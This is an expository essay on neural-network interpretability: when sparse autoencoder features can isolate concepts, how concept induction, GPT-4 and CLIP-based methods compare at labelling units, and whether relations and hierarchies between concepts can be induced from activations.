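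Part of the difficulty is geometric. In a sparse autoencoder with ReLU, a latent feature is active on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose all inputs lie along a line. If the inputs that show a concept occupy the middle, no single feature can pick them out, because any feature that covers the middle also covers one of the ends. Two features can pick them out together if one is active above the lower edge of the middle and the other below the upper edge. If the concept occupies both ends instead, requiring several features to be active at once can't pick it out, however many are used.

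Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove the general version. For a concept C within the set X of all inputs, some finite combination of features is active on exactly C if and only if

Conv(C) ∩ closure(X \ C) = ∅

Conv(C) is C with all the gaps between its points filled in, X \ C is everything outside the concept, and the closure adds that region's edge. No input outside the concept may lie among the inputs that show it. The result shows that suitable features can exist, but it does not show that training will find them.

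This is a good reason to use rules instead of naming features one at a time. A rule with several conditions can isolate a concept that no single predicate in it matches, and alternative rules for the same class can cover both ends of the line. Including pairs also increases the number of candidates from a hundred features from 100 to 5,050, although some pairs may never be active together.

Zhang and colleagues also question what "a single concept" means. They define a concept as a set of inputs, so every latent feature has exactly one concept, the set of inputs that activate it. A feature that is active for tigers and cars seems mixed because English has no word for "tiger or car". It may be a real mixture, or it may respond to a pattern that both share and that people have not named, but either way it is awkward to explain in human terms.

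Features can also disturb each other. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) define the interference between features i and j as

I = ρ · π · M

ρ is the overlap between their directions, π is the share of inputs that activate both, and M is the average product of their strengths on those inputs. Earlier measures used little besides the overlap. In the example with three inputs, the directions of features 1 and 3 have an overlap of 0.6, but if each input activates only one feature, π is zero and there is no interference. Conversely, a pair that is often active together at low strength can have the same I as a pair that is rarely active together but very strong. For someone checking predicates, the rare strong pair is probably the greater danger, because it can produce an error that hardly ever occurs in a sample.

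This affects predicates through the encoder, the half of the autoencoder that computes the strengths. If the encoder's weights for feature i overlap by 0.3 with the direction of feature j, and j has a strength of 10, the score of i rises by 3. With a cut-off of zero, that can make predicate i true even when its concept is absent from the input. A constant of −3 in the encoder would cancel the increase, but it would also lower the score when j is absent, so predicate i would be false for weak instances of its concept.

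Costa and Tolooshams trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The more constrained kinds reduced overlap mainly among features that were active together. Adding constants or giving the encoder more freedom left more overlap, particularly where the features reinforced each other. The researchers stress that overlap does not necessarily make the reconstruction worse. They did not measure how often overlap turns a predicate from false to true. A person who names features in the usual way, from the inputs that activate them most strongly, would probably not notice these cases.

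## Can a language model name the concepts?

To name a unit, a person has to look at many pictures and guess what they have in common. A large language model can make such guesses in seconds, and it has learned the vocabulary of many fields from its training text. It could therefore do part of the work of an ontology, though which part depends on what researchers give it.

### From tags or from pictures

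One method gives the language model only text. Researchers choose positive and negative pictures, as for concept induction, list the objects in each group in a prompt, and ask what the positive group has that the negative group lacks. The model can generalize from "oak" and "maple" to "tree" without a hierarchy, but somebody still has to list the objects in every picture.

The other approach needs no such lists. CLIP-Dissect (Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) uses CLIP, a model that turns pictures and words into vectors. A picture and a word that fits it get similar vectors. The method has three steps.

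1. The network processes a collection of pictures, and the researchers record each unit's activation on every picture.
2. CLIP measures how well each picture matches each word on a list.
3. For each unit, the method picks the word whose matches best follow the unit's activations. Its score favours words that fit the strongly activating pictures and marks down words that fit most pictures.

Here is an invented example with four pictures and two words:

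| Picture | Unit's activation | Match with "sink" | Match with "room" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom | 9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Kitchen | 8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Street | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Both "sink" and "room" fit the bathroom and the kitchen, but "room" also fits the bedroom, which hardly activates the unit. The unit's label is therefore "sink".

Newer vision-language models take pictures as input and write text about them, so they can propose names without a word list. The methods differ in where the names come from and in what links the pictures to them:

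| Method | Source of the names | Link between pictures and names |
|---|---|---|
| Concept induction with ECII | Wikipedia hierarchy | Annotators' object lists |
| Language model with tags | The model's training | Annotators' object lists |
| CLIP-Dissect | A word list | CLIP |
| Vision-language model | The model's training | The same model |

None of them provides constraints on what can occur together.

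### Which concepts do people prefer?

Barua, Widmer and Hitzler (2024), in *Concept Induction using LLMs*, compared GPT-4 with ECII and with people. They used 45 pairs of image sets from ADE20K, such as bakeries and apartment buildings, with eight pictures in each set. Each pair had three lists of seven concepts, each list meant to describe what the first set had and the second lacked.

ECII produced its list from the object tags, and the researchers took its seven best-scoring distinct concepts. They gave GPT-4 the same tags and asked for concepts about as general as the classes in the middle of ECII's hierarchy. The human list came from three people who looked at the pictures without tags. It started with the concepts all three had named, then those two had named, then randomly chosen ones if there was still room.

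Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, looked at both image sets and two of the three lists. They chose the list that better represented what the first set had and the second lacked. Each participant judged 15 pairs of image sets and compared all three lists for each pair.

| Comparison | Choices | Share | Pairs of image sets won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human over ECII | 3,282 to 693 | 83% | 44 of 45 |
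| Human over GPT-4 | 2,762 to 1,213 | 69% | 36 of 45, with 1 tie |
| GPT-4 over ECII | 2,514 to 1,461 | 63% | 31 of 45, with 2 ties |

The paper's participant counts don't add up. Barua and colleagues recruited 300 people and report that 253 passed every attention check, 22 failed one, and 35 failed more than one, which makes 310. They excluded the 35 and analysed the other 265. The 265 is probably right, since each comparison has 3,975 choices, exactly 15 per person. If so, either the 253 or the 22 is ten too high. The later journal version by Dalal and colleagues repeats these numbers.

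Participants' preferences varied widely between image sets. For bakeries, GPT-4's list included "Bakery Shop", "Pastry Display" and "Cake Counter", and participants preferred it even to the human list, by 63 to 21. ECII's list was "Basket, Bread, Cake, Ceiling, Floor, Person, Wall". But for beauty salons, GPT-4's list included "Furniture", "Building Structures" and "Public Transport", and participants preferred ECII's list, which included mirror, sink and hair dryer, by 66 to 22. Barua and colleagues suspect that "Public Transport" came from the tags, which included "streetcar", "tram" and "trolley car".

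To put the lists on a common scale, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each list an ability score. For lists A and B with the scores a and b, it predicts

P(A preferred to B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

ECII's score is fixed at 0. For bakeries, GPT-4 scored 1.98 and the human list 0.99. The predicted share of participants preferring GPT-4's list to the human one was therefore 73%, and the actual share was 75%. Over all 45 pairs, the human lists averaged 1.77 and GPT-4's averaged 0.72, but GPT-4's scores ranged from −1.68 (hotel rooms against cockpits) to 2.97 (supermarkets against restaurants). GPT-4's description of a single group of pictures may therefore be excellent or poor.

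*Towards Human-Compatible XAI* (Widmer, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment on the same image sets, with semi-random concepts as a lower baseline. According to Barua and colleagues, participants found ECII's concepts more meaningful than the semi-random ones but less accurate than human ones. They chose the human list over ECII's 87% of the time, close to the 83% in the later experiment. ECII's concepts therefore tell people something about the pictures, even though they sound less natural.

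Neither result is much evidence about neural networks. The image sets came from scene categories, not from a network's activations, and the underlying classifier was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, that used object tags. The participants judged how well a list described two groups of pictures. "Bakery" describes pictures of bakeries very well, but it hardly helps explain why a network outputs *bakery*. ECII's "ceiling, floor, wall" is a dull description, but those objects distinguish the inside of a shop from the outside of an apartment building, and a network might well rely on them.

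### Which labels fit the units?

Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods for Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis*, used concept induction, GPT-4 and CLIP-Dissect to label the 64 units of the scene classifier from the crosswalk example. They then ran the confirmation test and the statistical comparison on all three sets of labels, using new pictures from Google Images.

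The researchers gave GPT-4 the object tags of the pictures that strongly activated a unit and asked for three "classes of objects or general scenario" that distinguished these pictures from the weakly activating ones. They tested only one of the three answers, which they picked at random, according to Barua's *Concept Induction Using LLMs*, a doctoral paper that covers both studies. CLIP-Dissect chose its concepts from 20,000 common English words.

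Dalal and colleagues report 19 distinct, statistically validated labels for concept induction, 12 for GPT-4 and 5 for CLIP-Dissect. They conclude that concept induction did best. The comparison changes if one counts units in their detailed results instead of distinct labels.

| | Concept induction | GPT-4 | CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units whose label passed the confirmation test | 20 | 27 | 8 |
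| Of these, units that passed the statistical comparison | 19 | 25 | 8 |
| Distinct labels on those units, as reported | 19 | 12 | 5 |
| Distinct labels on those units, recounted | 18 | 14 | 5 |

Concept induction has 18 distinct labels because "skyscraper" occurs twice, and Barua's doctoral paper also gives 18. GPT-4 has 14, because the labels of its two failed units, "Living Room" and "Urban Street Scene", passed for other units. The figure of 12 looks like the result of subtracting those two units from 14. One of the two failures may also be a misprint. The unit labelled "Urban Street Scene" has a z-score of −2.4, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.016, but the table prints 0.164. If 0.016 is correct, GPT-4 would have 26 validated units.

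Dalal and colleagues leave out repeated labels because they regard a second test of the same concept as redundant. This makes sense for measuring the variety of a vocabulary, but two units may respond to the same thing, and then the same label is correct for both. Someone who wants to know what a network's units respond to will care more about how many of them have a good label. GPT-4 found passing labels for 27 units and concept induction for 20, with 16 units labelled successfully by both.

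GPT-4's labels are less informative, though. Of its 25 validated units, 20 have labels such as "Kitchen", "Bathroom Interior" or "Street Scene". Like "snowy_mountain" in the SUN2012 experiment, these are the network's own output categories, slightly reworded. Merging variants such as "Kitchen" and "Kitchen Scene" reduces GPT-4's 14 distinct labels to 11. Concept induction mostly found parts of scenes, such as a night table, a shower stall or a central reservation. These are more informative about what the network might use to recognise a bedroom or a highway.

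The next table compares the labels for five units. The first percentage is how often pictures found under the label activated the unit, and the second is how often pictures found under the same method's other labels did.

| Unit | Concept induction | GPT-4 | CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cross_walk: 89%, 29% | Street Scene: 92%, 30% | restaurants: 32%, 34% |
| 16 | mountain, bushes: 87%, 25% | Urban Landscape: 74%, 28% | bathroom: 2%, 32% |
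| 17 | stem: 31%, 32% | Dining Room: 94%, 46% | furnished: 62%, 36% |
| 18 | slope: 92%, 70% | Outdoor Scenery: 92%, 74% | dining: 93%, 74% |
| 41 | open_fireplace, coffee_table: 89%, 16% | Living Room: 95%, 42% | bedroom: 65%, 34% |

For unit 1, "Street Scene" fits about as well as "cross_walk", which supports the earlier suspicion that the unit responds to roads in general. GPT-4 does best on unit 17, where the competing label "stem" fits no better than chance. "Living Room" is a reasonable label for unit 41, but the unit seems to respond more specifically to pictures with an open fireplace and a coffee table.

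Unit 18 shows that passing the test can be weak evidence for a label. "Slope", "Outdoor Scenery" and "dining" all passed, although they have little in common. About 70% or more of all other pictures also activated this unit, so almost any label had a good chance of reaching 80%.

Both concept induction and GPT-4 had passing labels on 16 units. The gap between the two percentages was larger for GPT-4 on 12 of these units and for concept induction on the other four. This comparison is rough because the two methods' "other" pictures came from different searches. GPT-4's mainly showed whole rooms and streets, while concept induction's included teapots and soap dispensers.

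Dalal and colleagues also checked whether the concepts were present in the layer as a whole. For each concept, they trained a classifier on the activations of all 64 units to separate pictures found under the concept's name from pictures without it. Linear classifiers averaged 91.5% accuracy on test pictures for concept induction's 69 concepts, 91.6% for CLIP-Dissect's 22 and 87.6% for GPT-4's 21. The difference between concept induction and CLIP-Dissect was not significant.

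The researchers then averaged only concept induction's 22 best concepts, which raised its average to 96.0%. They argue that this makes the number of concepts equal. But it compares the best third of one method's concepts with all of another's, so it doesn't show that concept induction is better.

The classifiers show that a label that is wrong for one unit can still name something the layer represents elsewhere. None of the new pictures for the label "paper towels, jar" activated its unit, yet the classifiers recognised pictures of paper towels with 92% accuracy and pictures of jars with at least 93%. The information seems to be spread over several units, although the classifiers may also have learned to tell close-ups of household products from other pictures.

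### A good description and a correct label

The two studies seem to disagree, because people preferred GPT-4's concepts in one, while Dalal and colleagues ranked concept induction highest in the other. Part of the disagreement comes from counting distinct labels instead of units. The rest can arise because the studies measured different things. The first asked participants which words best described some pictures, while the second tested whether a label predicted which new pictures would activate a unit.

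A label can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose a unit responds to white tiles, and the pictures that activate it most strongly all show bathrooms. "Bathroom" describes those pictures well, and most people would choose it over "tile". But the unit would also respond to a tiled butcher's shop, and not to a bathroom with wooden walls. Barua also raises the possibility that concepts which work well for people may not show what a unit responds to.

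The conditions of the second study were also unequal, in several ways:

- GPT-4 received the tags of only one negative picture per class, because all the negative tags would have made the prompt too long. ECII used all the negative pictures. With so few negatives, many broad labels separate the two groups, so there is little reason to prefer a narrow one.
- The prompt invited GPT-4 to name a "general scenario". Concept induction had no access to the pictures' scene categories.
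- ECII's label was its highest-ranked answer, but GPT-4's was one of three, apparently chosen at random.
- CLIP-Dissect could only choose from its 20,000 words. Its answers included "restaurants" for seven units and "mississauga", a Canadian city, for one. On the other hand, it was the only method that needed no object lists.

The group that developed concept induction also ran both rival methods. They probably knew how to set up their own method well and had less reason to tune the others. There is no sign of bad faith, since the same group produced the study in which people preferred GPT-4, but an independent comparison would be more convincing.

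Both results are about GPT-4 as it was in 2024. Current models accept much longer prompts, so a repetition could include all the negative tags. It could also give the model the pictures themselves and, as Barua and colleagues suggest, ask for objects instead of scenes. Neither study seems to have been repeated with a current model. In their 2026 study of crop-image classifiers, Dalal and colleagues used a language model to select descriptors, but the labels still came from DL-Learner. Newer models may not make GPT-4's odd mistakes, but they may still give vague scene names.

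### Learning from near misses

The choice of negative examples matters for vision-language models too. Many methods give the model only the pictures that activate a unit most strongly. If a unit responds to cartons and the collection contains many pictures of cats in cartons, the model may well label the unit "cat".

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) pairs each picture that strongly activates a unit with a similar picture that activates it less than average. A model such as CLIP is used to find the most similar one. For example, a picture of a cat in a carton might be paired with a picture of a cat on a carpet.

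A vision-language model first generates candidate labels from the image pairs. It receives one grid of activating pictures and one grid of their partners, and is prompted to name what appears only in the first grid. This resembles concept induction, except that the negative examples are near misses rather than all pictures that leave the unit inactive. A picture of a highway also leaves the carton unit inactive, but it can't show whether the unit responds to the cat or the carton because it contains neither.

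The pairs then help to choose among the candidates. Let φ(x⁺) be the vector of an activating picture and φ(x⁻) the vector of its partner, both of length 1. The method subtracts part of what they share:

v = φ(x⁺) − γ · ⟨φ(x⁺), φ(x⁻)⟩ · φ(x⁻)

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which measures how much two vectors overlap, and γ lies between 0 and 1. The method combines the results for all pairs, giving more weight to pictures with stronger activations, and picks the label whose vector overlaps most with the total.

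Suppose the first number of a vector stands for "carton" and the second for "cat". The vector for the cat in the carton is (0.6, 0.8) and the vector for the cat on the carpet is (0, 1), so their inner product is 0.8.

| γ | v | Score of "carton" | Score of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | 0 |

Without subtraction, "cat" wins. With half of the overlap removed, "carton" does.

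Subtracting everything is risky when the right label resembles the distraction. Suppose a unit responds to spiderwebs, and "spider" is (0, 1), "spiderweb" is (0.8, 0.6) and "net" is (1, 0). The activating picture shows a web and its partner shows a spider. With γ = 1, the result is (0.8, 0), which gives "spiderweb" a score of 0.64 and "net" a score of 0.8, so the unit gets the wrong label. With γ = 0.5, the result is (0.8, 0.3), and "spiderweb" scores 0.82, slightly above the 0.8 for "net". Bouanani and colleagues therefore leave γ adjustable. These vectors are invented, and a user with a real unit doesn't know the right label, so can't use it to set γ.

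An earlier method, FALCON, also used contrast. As Bouanani and colleagues describe it, FALCON extracts words separately for the activating and the contrasting pictures and deletes the words that occur in both lists, so a partly relevant word disappears completely. FALCON's developers also found that only about 20% of units met their criteria for being explainable, and turned to groups of units. The new method reduces the weight of shared content gradually and works for any single unit, which is convenient but means that a unit with no clear meaning still gets a label.

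The researchers tried the approach on convolutional networks and on latent features from sparse autoencoders. They report that the labels became more specific and predicted activations better, both on images generated from the labels and on real images.

Their medical case comes closest to the problem of a missing ontology. They labelled units of a network that classifies skin lesions, using a public collection of skin photographs, and report better labels there too. Contrast should be especially useful here because all the pictures show a lesion on skin, whether or not they activate the unit. A description of the activating pictures alone is likely to be no more specific than "a mole", and the patterns that Bouanani and colleagues associate with malignancy are much subtler.

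The researchers did this without an ontology of skin diseases, but they needed WhyLesion-CLIP, a version of CLIP made for skin lesions. Specialised knowledge is still necessary, but it now comes from a model trained on material from the domain. A field with neither an ontology nor its own version of CLIP would have to rely on the general version, which may not distinguish between two kinds of leaf blight.

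Other recent work also tries to base proposed names on the images. Concept-RuleNet ties a model's proposed symbols to training images, so that they don't come from class names alone. La Rosa and colleagues produce compositional labels such as "bed or sofa" using open-vocabulary segmentation, in which a model marks the area of an image that matches a given word. Network Dissection and NeSyFOLD need people to draw these areas by hand. If the model marks them accurately enough, such labels become possible for image collections that nobody has annotated.

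### Does an opaque explainer defeat the purpose?

Language models and CLIP are large neural networks that nobody fully understands. Dalal and colleagues object that using one to explain another network adds "yet another black box". For this reason, they call a related method, which uses the older language model GPT-3 to generate its concepts, somewhat self-defeating. With concept induction, by contrast, a person can trace a label back through the hierarchy to the tags of particular pictures.

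Barua, who wants language models to replace concept induction systems, accepts that this is a problem. The doctoral paper proposes training an open model to imitate a symbolic reasoner and produce class expressions, which a program could then check against description logic.

Others can reply that a label is a hypothesis, which one can test without knowing how somebody came up with it. If 95% of new kitchen pictures activate a unit and few other pictures do, "kitchen" is a good label, whether it came from a reasoner, GPT-4 or a guess. Dalal and colleagues in effect treat labels this way when they apply the same confirmation test to all three methods.

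This reply seems right when the question is whether a label is correct. The logical steps that led to "paper towels, jar" were completely transparent, but the label was still wrong. A trace shows why the program proposed a label, given the tags and the hierarchy, but not how the unit responds to other pictures.

The trace is useful when something goes wrong. A person who doubts "pictures that contain somebody" can look up which pictures the program counted and find the missing tag for the man on the forklift. When GPT-4 produced "Public Transport" for beauty salons, Barua and colleagues could only speculate about why. Concept induction is also easier to repeat. Anyone who has the files can run ECII again in ten years, whereas a provider can change or withdraw a language model. Dalal and colleagues also warn that GPT-4's output may vary slightly even at its most predictable setting.

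Failures of opaque methods are also harder to notice. When DL-Learner finds nothing useful, it may return "Thing", which no reader will mistake for an explanation, but a language model will usually still answer with a fluent phrase. If a unit responds to a pattern that people have no word for, the model will probably give the nearest familiar concept, which may be close enough to pass a lenient test. Asking the model to say when it finds no common feature might help, but someone would have to check how reliably it does so.

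The reply also assumes that the test is independent of the method that proposed the label. If CLIP both picks a label and decides which new pictures match it, the same error can produce a wrong label and then make that label pass the test. Bouanani and colleagues reduce this risk by using generated pictures and a different matching model, SigLIP. But CLIP, SigLIP and picture generators all learn from pictures paired with text, so they may share some mistakes.

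Anyone can catch such mistakes with everyday objects by checking whether the test pictures show, say, a carton. Checking pictures of skin lesions or crop diseases takes an expert. A language model can save that expert from having to name hundreds of units, but the expert still has to decide whether a generated picture shows the labeled pattern.

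## Can relations between concepts be induced as well?

Labelling every unit gives a list of concepts, but an ontology also needs the relations between them. The list may contain "oak" and "tree" without stating that oaks are trees, so a program can't use it to shorten a rule that names forty species of tree. Researchers have tried to get these relations from labelled examples, from the way concepts occur together, and from language models.

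### Reading concepts off the activations

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2021), in *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, started with an ontology and linked networks to it. Their pictures show simple drawn trains in the style of Michalski's exercise. A wagon with a circle inside is a passenger car, and a wagon with other shapes inside is a freight wagon. The researchers trained three convolutional networks, one for each of three types of train, and each classified about 99% of its test pictures correctly. Their ontology defines the types in steps. For type B, these include:

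TypeB ≡ PassengerTrain ⊔ LongFreightTrain
LongFreightTrain ≡ LongTrain ⊓ FreightTrain

(The sign ≡ means that both sides describe the same class.)

The networks never received these definitions. To see whether they encode a concept such as FreightTrain anyway, the researchers trained a mapping network, a classifier with at most 16 units that takes the large network's activations as input and predicts whether the concept applies. For each concept, they used 800 labelled pictures for training and another 200 for validation.

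De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite tried eleven concepts on each network. The mapping networks usually did best on concepts that matter for the network's own type of train and worst on the others. They could not read "has a wagon with an open roof", which matters for none of the types, from any of the three networks. This contrast is useful evidence because a mapping network with some 10,000 inputs might learn a concept by itself, even if the large network did not represent it. One exception was "long train", which was readable from the type C network although it is irrelevant to type C. The researchers attribute this to the dataset, in which most type C trains are long.

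For the four best relevant concepts per network, accuracy ranged from 93.7% to 99.5%. Some concepts needed very few of the 10,480 available activations. A mapping network recognised empty trains from two and "war trains" from four. A train is type A if it is either of these, so it makes sense that the network being explained represents them compactly.

A reasoner then combined the concepts with the ontology. For one picture, it concluded that the train was type B because it was both long and a freight train. In tests of 1,000 pictures per network, every justification found for a picture used only correctly read concepts in 85.5%, 94.2% and 90.6% of cases. These figures give little evidence of how the networks reached their outputs. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite acknowledge that their justifications are plausible accounts of the output and may not match the network's actual process.

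### Inducing the definitions

A follow-up, *Logic Based Explanations for Neural Networks* (Leite, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022), removes the ontology. It keeps the mapping networks and uses an induction program to define the three types in terms of the mapped concepts. The table shows how faithfully these definitions reproduced the networks' outputs for three sets of concepts.

| Concepts supplied | Type A | Type B | Type C |
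|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven concepts about trains and wagons | 99.7% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Six kinds of train | 99.8% | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| Ten statements about wagons | 94.6% | 97.5% | 98.2% |

With the statements about wagons, the definition of type A was

(∃has.PassengerCar ⊔ ¬∃has.FreightWagon) ⊓ (∃has.ReinforcedCar ⊔ ¬∃has.PassengerCar)

This is easier to understand case by case. If the train has a passenger car, the second bracket requires a reinforced car too. If it has none, the first bracket forbids freight wagons. A type A train therefore has either a passenger car and a reinforced car, or no loaded wagon at all, which is what the original ontology means by "war train or empty train". The program recovered the content of the definition but did not introduce the two intermediate concepts, because nothing required them. The fidelity for type A has a standard deviation of about ten points,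 so some runs probably produced a much worse definition.

For type B, the induced definition leaves something out:

∃has.(LongWagon ⊓ PassengerCar) ⊔ (≥3 has.Wagon ⊓ ≥2 has.FreightWagon)

In the ontology, a train with at least two passenger cars is type B, even if those cars are short. A train with two short passenger cars and nothing else is type B according to the ontology but not according to the induced definition. A fidelity of 97.5% is compatible with such disagreements.

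These are good results, but the experiment depends on the ontology more than it seems to. The ontology defines the three types using exactly these six kinds of train as alternatives, so the program only had to join the right pairs with "or". Someone who had never seen the ontology would be unlikely to think of labelling pictures as "long freight train".

People also supplied the role "has". The expression ∃has.(LongWagon ⊓ PassengerCar) was on the list of supplied concepts, with its own mapping network. The program could not have built it from "has a long wagon" and "has a passenger car", because the long wagon and the passenger car may be different wagons. The program also did not learn how the concepts relate. One of its definitions contains "a passenger train that is not an empty train", where the second half is redundant given what the words mean.

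Labelling the pictures takes the most effort. With 1,000 pictures, as in the 2021 study, ten concepts require 10,000 yes-or-no judgements. Still, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite found that networks trained on the pictures themselves usually needed more labels to reach the same accuracy. This much labelling may be practical for trains, but not for skin lesions that only a dermatologist can label.

### What a table of examples implies

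Formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics, derives relations between concepts from a table of ticks. Ozaki (2021), in *Learning Description Logic Ontologies Five Approaches. Where Do They Stand?*, explains how researchers have adapted it to build ontologies. Here is a small table of pictures and predicates:

| | Bed | Pillow | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture 1 (bedroom) | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Picture 2 (sofa) | | ✓ | ✓ |
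| Picture 3 (desk) | | | ✓ |

A formal concept is a pair (A, B), where A contains all the pictures that have every predicate in B, and B contains all the predicates that the pictures in A share. The pair ({1, 2}, {pillow}) qualifies. The pair ({1}, {bed}) does not, because picture 1 also has a pillow. This table has six formal concepts:

| Pictures | Shared predicates |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | none |
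| 1, 2 | pillow |
| 2, 3 | lamp |
| 1 | bed, pillow |
| 2 | pillow, lamp |
| none | bed, pillow, lamp |

One formal concept lies below another if its pictures are among the other's pictures. "Bed, pillow" therefore lies below "pillow", just as "oak" lies below "tree" in an ontology. The table also yields implications between sets of predicates, where B₁ → B₂ holds if every picture with all the predicates in B₁ also has all those in B₂. Here "bed → pillow" holds, and every other implication that holds follows from it.

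A probe set of 300 hotel rooms would probably give the same implication, that every bed has a pillow. If somebody copied it into an ontology as a law, a reasoner would conclude that a bare hospital mattress is not a bed. Random sampling would help, but even if 300 randomly chosen beds all had pillows, up to about 1% of beds could still lack one (at 95% confidence). And even if every bed in the world had a pillow, a bed would still be a bed after its pillow was removed, and a definition has to get that case right although no picture shows it.

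More pictures do remove false implications, since one counterexample is enough. But one missed tick removes a true implication just as easily. Association rule mining, a related method, therefore accepts rules with exceptions and measures their confidence:

confidence(B₁ → B₂) = (examples with B₁ and B₂) / (examples with B₁)

Ozaki points out that such rules don't combine as logical statements should. In Ozaki's shopping-basket example, "products 3 and 4 → product 1" and "product 1 → product 2" each have a confidence of 75%. Together they logically imply "products 3 and 4 → product 2", but the confidence of that rule is only 50%. With a threshold of 70%, the method accepts the first two rules but rejects the third.

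The table also treats an empty cell as "no", whereas description logic treats missing information as unknown. And a finite table can't support statements such as "every human has a human parent", because the chain of parents has to stop somewhere in the data. Some methods deal with both problems by asking an expert whether a proposed implication should hold. Ozaki describes an implication from a table as a candidate for the ontology, which seems right for "bed → pillow".

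### A very large hierarchy of fruit

Hirth and Hanika (2022), in *Conceptual Views of Neural Networks*, apply formal concept analysis to a network's last hidden layer. They make one table of each unit's activation on each input and another of the weight connecting each unit to each class. A threshold for each table turns every unit into two predicates, "above the threshold" and "not above it", so the same predicates describe both inputs and classes.

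To test the tables, they assigned each picture to the class whose row was closest to the picture's own row, and compared the result with the network's output. They did this before and after applying the thresholds. These are five of the 24 ImageNet networks they examined:

| Network | Activation function | Fidelity with numbers | Fidelity with predicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | ReLU | 94.5% | 55.2% |
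| DenseNet201 | ReLU | 97.2% | 0.0% |
| ResNet152V2 | ReLU | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| EfficientNet B0 | Swish | 94.4% | 75.8% |
| EfficientNet B7 | Swish | 98.5% | 95.7% |

Hirth and Hanika attribute the failures to ReLU, whose outputs are never negative, so "not above the threshold" means little. If nearly all activations in a layer are above zero, nearly all pictures get the same description.

The researchers recommend tanh, a function with values between −1 and 1. On Fruits-360, a collection of 131 kinds of fruit and vegetables, five networks with tanh layers reached a fidelity of 96% to almost 100% with predicates. Decision trees over the same predicates reached 88% to 99%. But for four of these networks, the researchers had added and trained new layers, the last with only 16 units. This approach doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing ReLU network.

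The hierarchies are also too large to read. With 16 units, they contained between 126,487 and 134,100 formal concepts, or about a thousand for every kind of fruit. With 32 units, they contained more than three million. Leaving out the "not above" predicates reduced the 16-unit hierarchies to between 5,200 and 6,573 formal concepts, which is still too many to read.

Small sections are more useful. In one network, the predicates for a plum and a kind of cherry were identical, whereas in another the two fruits were quite distinct. This shows a developer which classes a layer distinguishes, even if no unit has a name. To get names, Hirth and Hanika had to add descriptions of the fruits' shapes and colours and their scientific classification from Wikipedia. One resulting rule, with a confidence of about 54%, predicts "orange" when three particular units are all at or below their thresholds.

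### Do sparse autoencoders learn hierarchies?

A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into latent features, may contain both a "tennis" feature and a "tennis racket" feature. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, ask when such features form a proper hierarchy. They set out seven requirements:

| Requirement | Example with the parent "tennis" |
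|---|---|
| Interpretability | People can understand "tennis" and "tennis racket" |
| Hierarchical abstractness | "Tennis racket" is more specific than "tennis" |
| Sibling similarity | The children of "tennis" belong together |
| Activation implication | When "tennis racket" is active, so is "tennis" |
| Activation dominance | "Tennis" is usually at least as strong as "tennis racket" |
| Frequent refinement | When "tennis" is active, one of its children often is too |
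| Conditional correlation | "Tennis" is stronger when its active children are stronger |

The metrics need no human labels. For a parent p and a child c with the strengths a_p and a_c, three of them are

implication = P(p is active | c is active)
dominance = P(a_p ≥ a_c | both are active)
refinement = P(at least one child of p is active | p is active)

Suppose "tennis racket" is active on 20 pictures. "Tennis" is active on 18 of those, and on 6 of the 18 it is at least as strongly active as "tennis racket". Implication is then 18/20, or 0.9, but dominance is only 6/18, or 0.33. If "tennis" is active on 180 pictures in total and has no other children, refinement is 18/180, or 0.1.

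Grandien and colleagues judge how abstract a feature is by how similar the pictures that activate it are to each other. A parent concept's pictures should be more varied than its child's. This test gave the right direction for 94% of the links in ImageNet's existing class hierarchy, so it seems to measure abstractness.

The researchers trained six kinds of autoencoder on CLIP's image representations, and repeated the experiment with two other models. Only H-SAE comes with an explicit hierarchy. For the others, they linked feature p to feature c if p was active in at least 90% of the cases where c was active, with each case weighted by c's strength, and then removed links that looked like noise. The table shows the results for CLIP.

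| Autoencoder | How it differs | Features in the hierarchy | Features at level 3 or deeper | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | Keeps the 64 strongest features | 2,120 | 80 | Sensible groups, but children are rarely active with their parents |
| EWG-SAE | Penalises separate groups of features differently | 974 | 3 | No better than TopK |
| ArchMSAE | Also has to reconstruct from smaller sets of features | 1,012 | 2 | Mostly abstract features, without clear levels |
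| ActMSAE | Trains with several limits on how many features may be active | 3,341 | 1,147 | Children are often active with their parents |
| H-SAE | Has a fixed two-level structure | 6,137 | 0 | Consistent activity, but children are rarely more specific than parents |
| MP-SAE | Adds features one at a time to explain what is left | 0 | 0 | No links found |

ActMSAE did best and was the only one with a substantial third level. But about 1,700 of its features are active on mostly the same pictures as their closest sibling, so part of the hierarchy may be near-duplicates. Most of H-SAE's children lack a clear concept, so a fixed structure guarantees very little about meaning.

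All six autoencoders used the same activations, yet one produced no hierarchy and another put every feature into a hierarchy. Grandien and colleagues conclude that the difficulties come mainly from autoencoder training, not from the underlying model. It would therefore be a mistake to treat any of these hierarchies as the network's own ontology.

The links also rest on the same kind of evidence as "bed → pillow", and this is visible in some of them. One hierarchy places angels under birds, probably because of their wings. Another puts swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables under "pool", because CLIP learned from captions, where these things share a word. A third groups the moon and plants with birds in flight, apparently because they occur in similar pictures.

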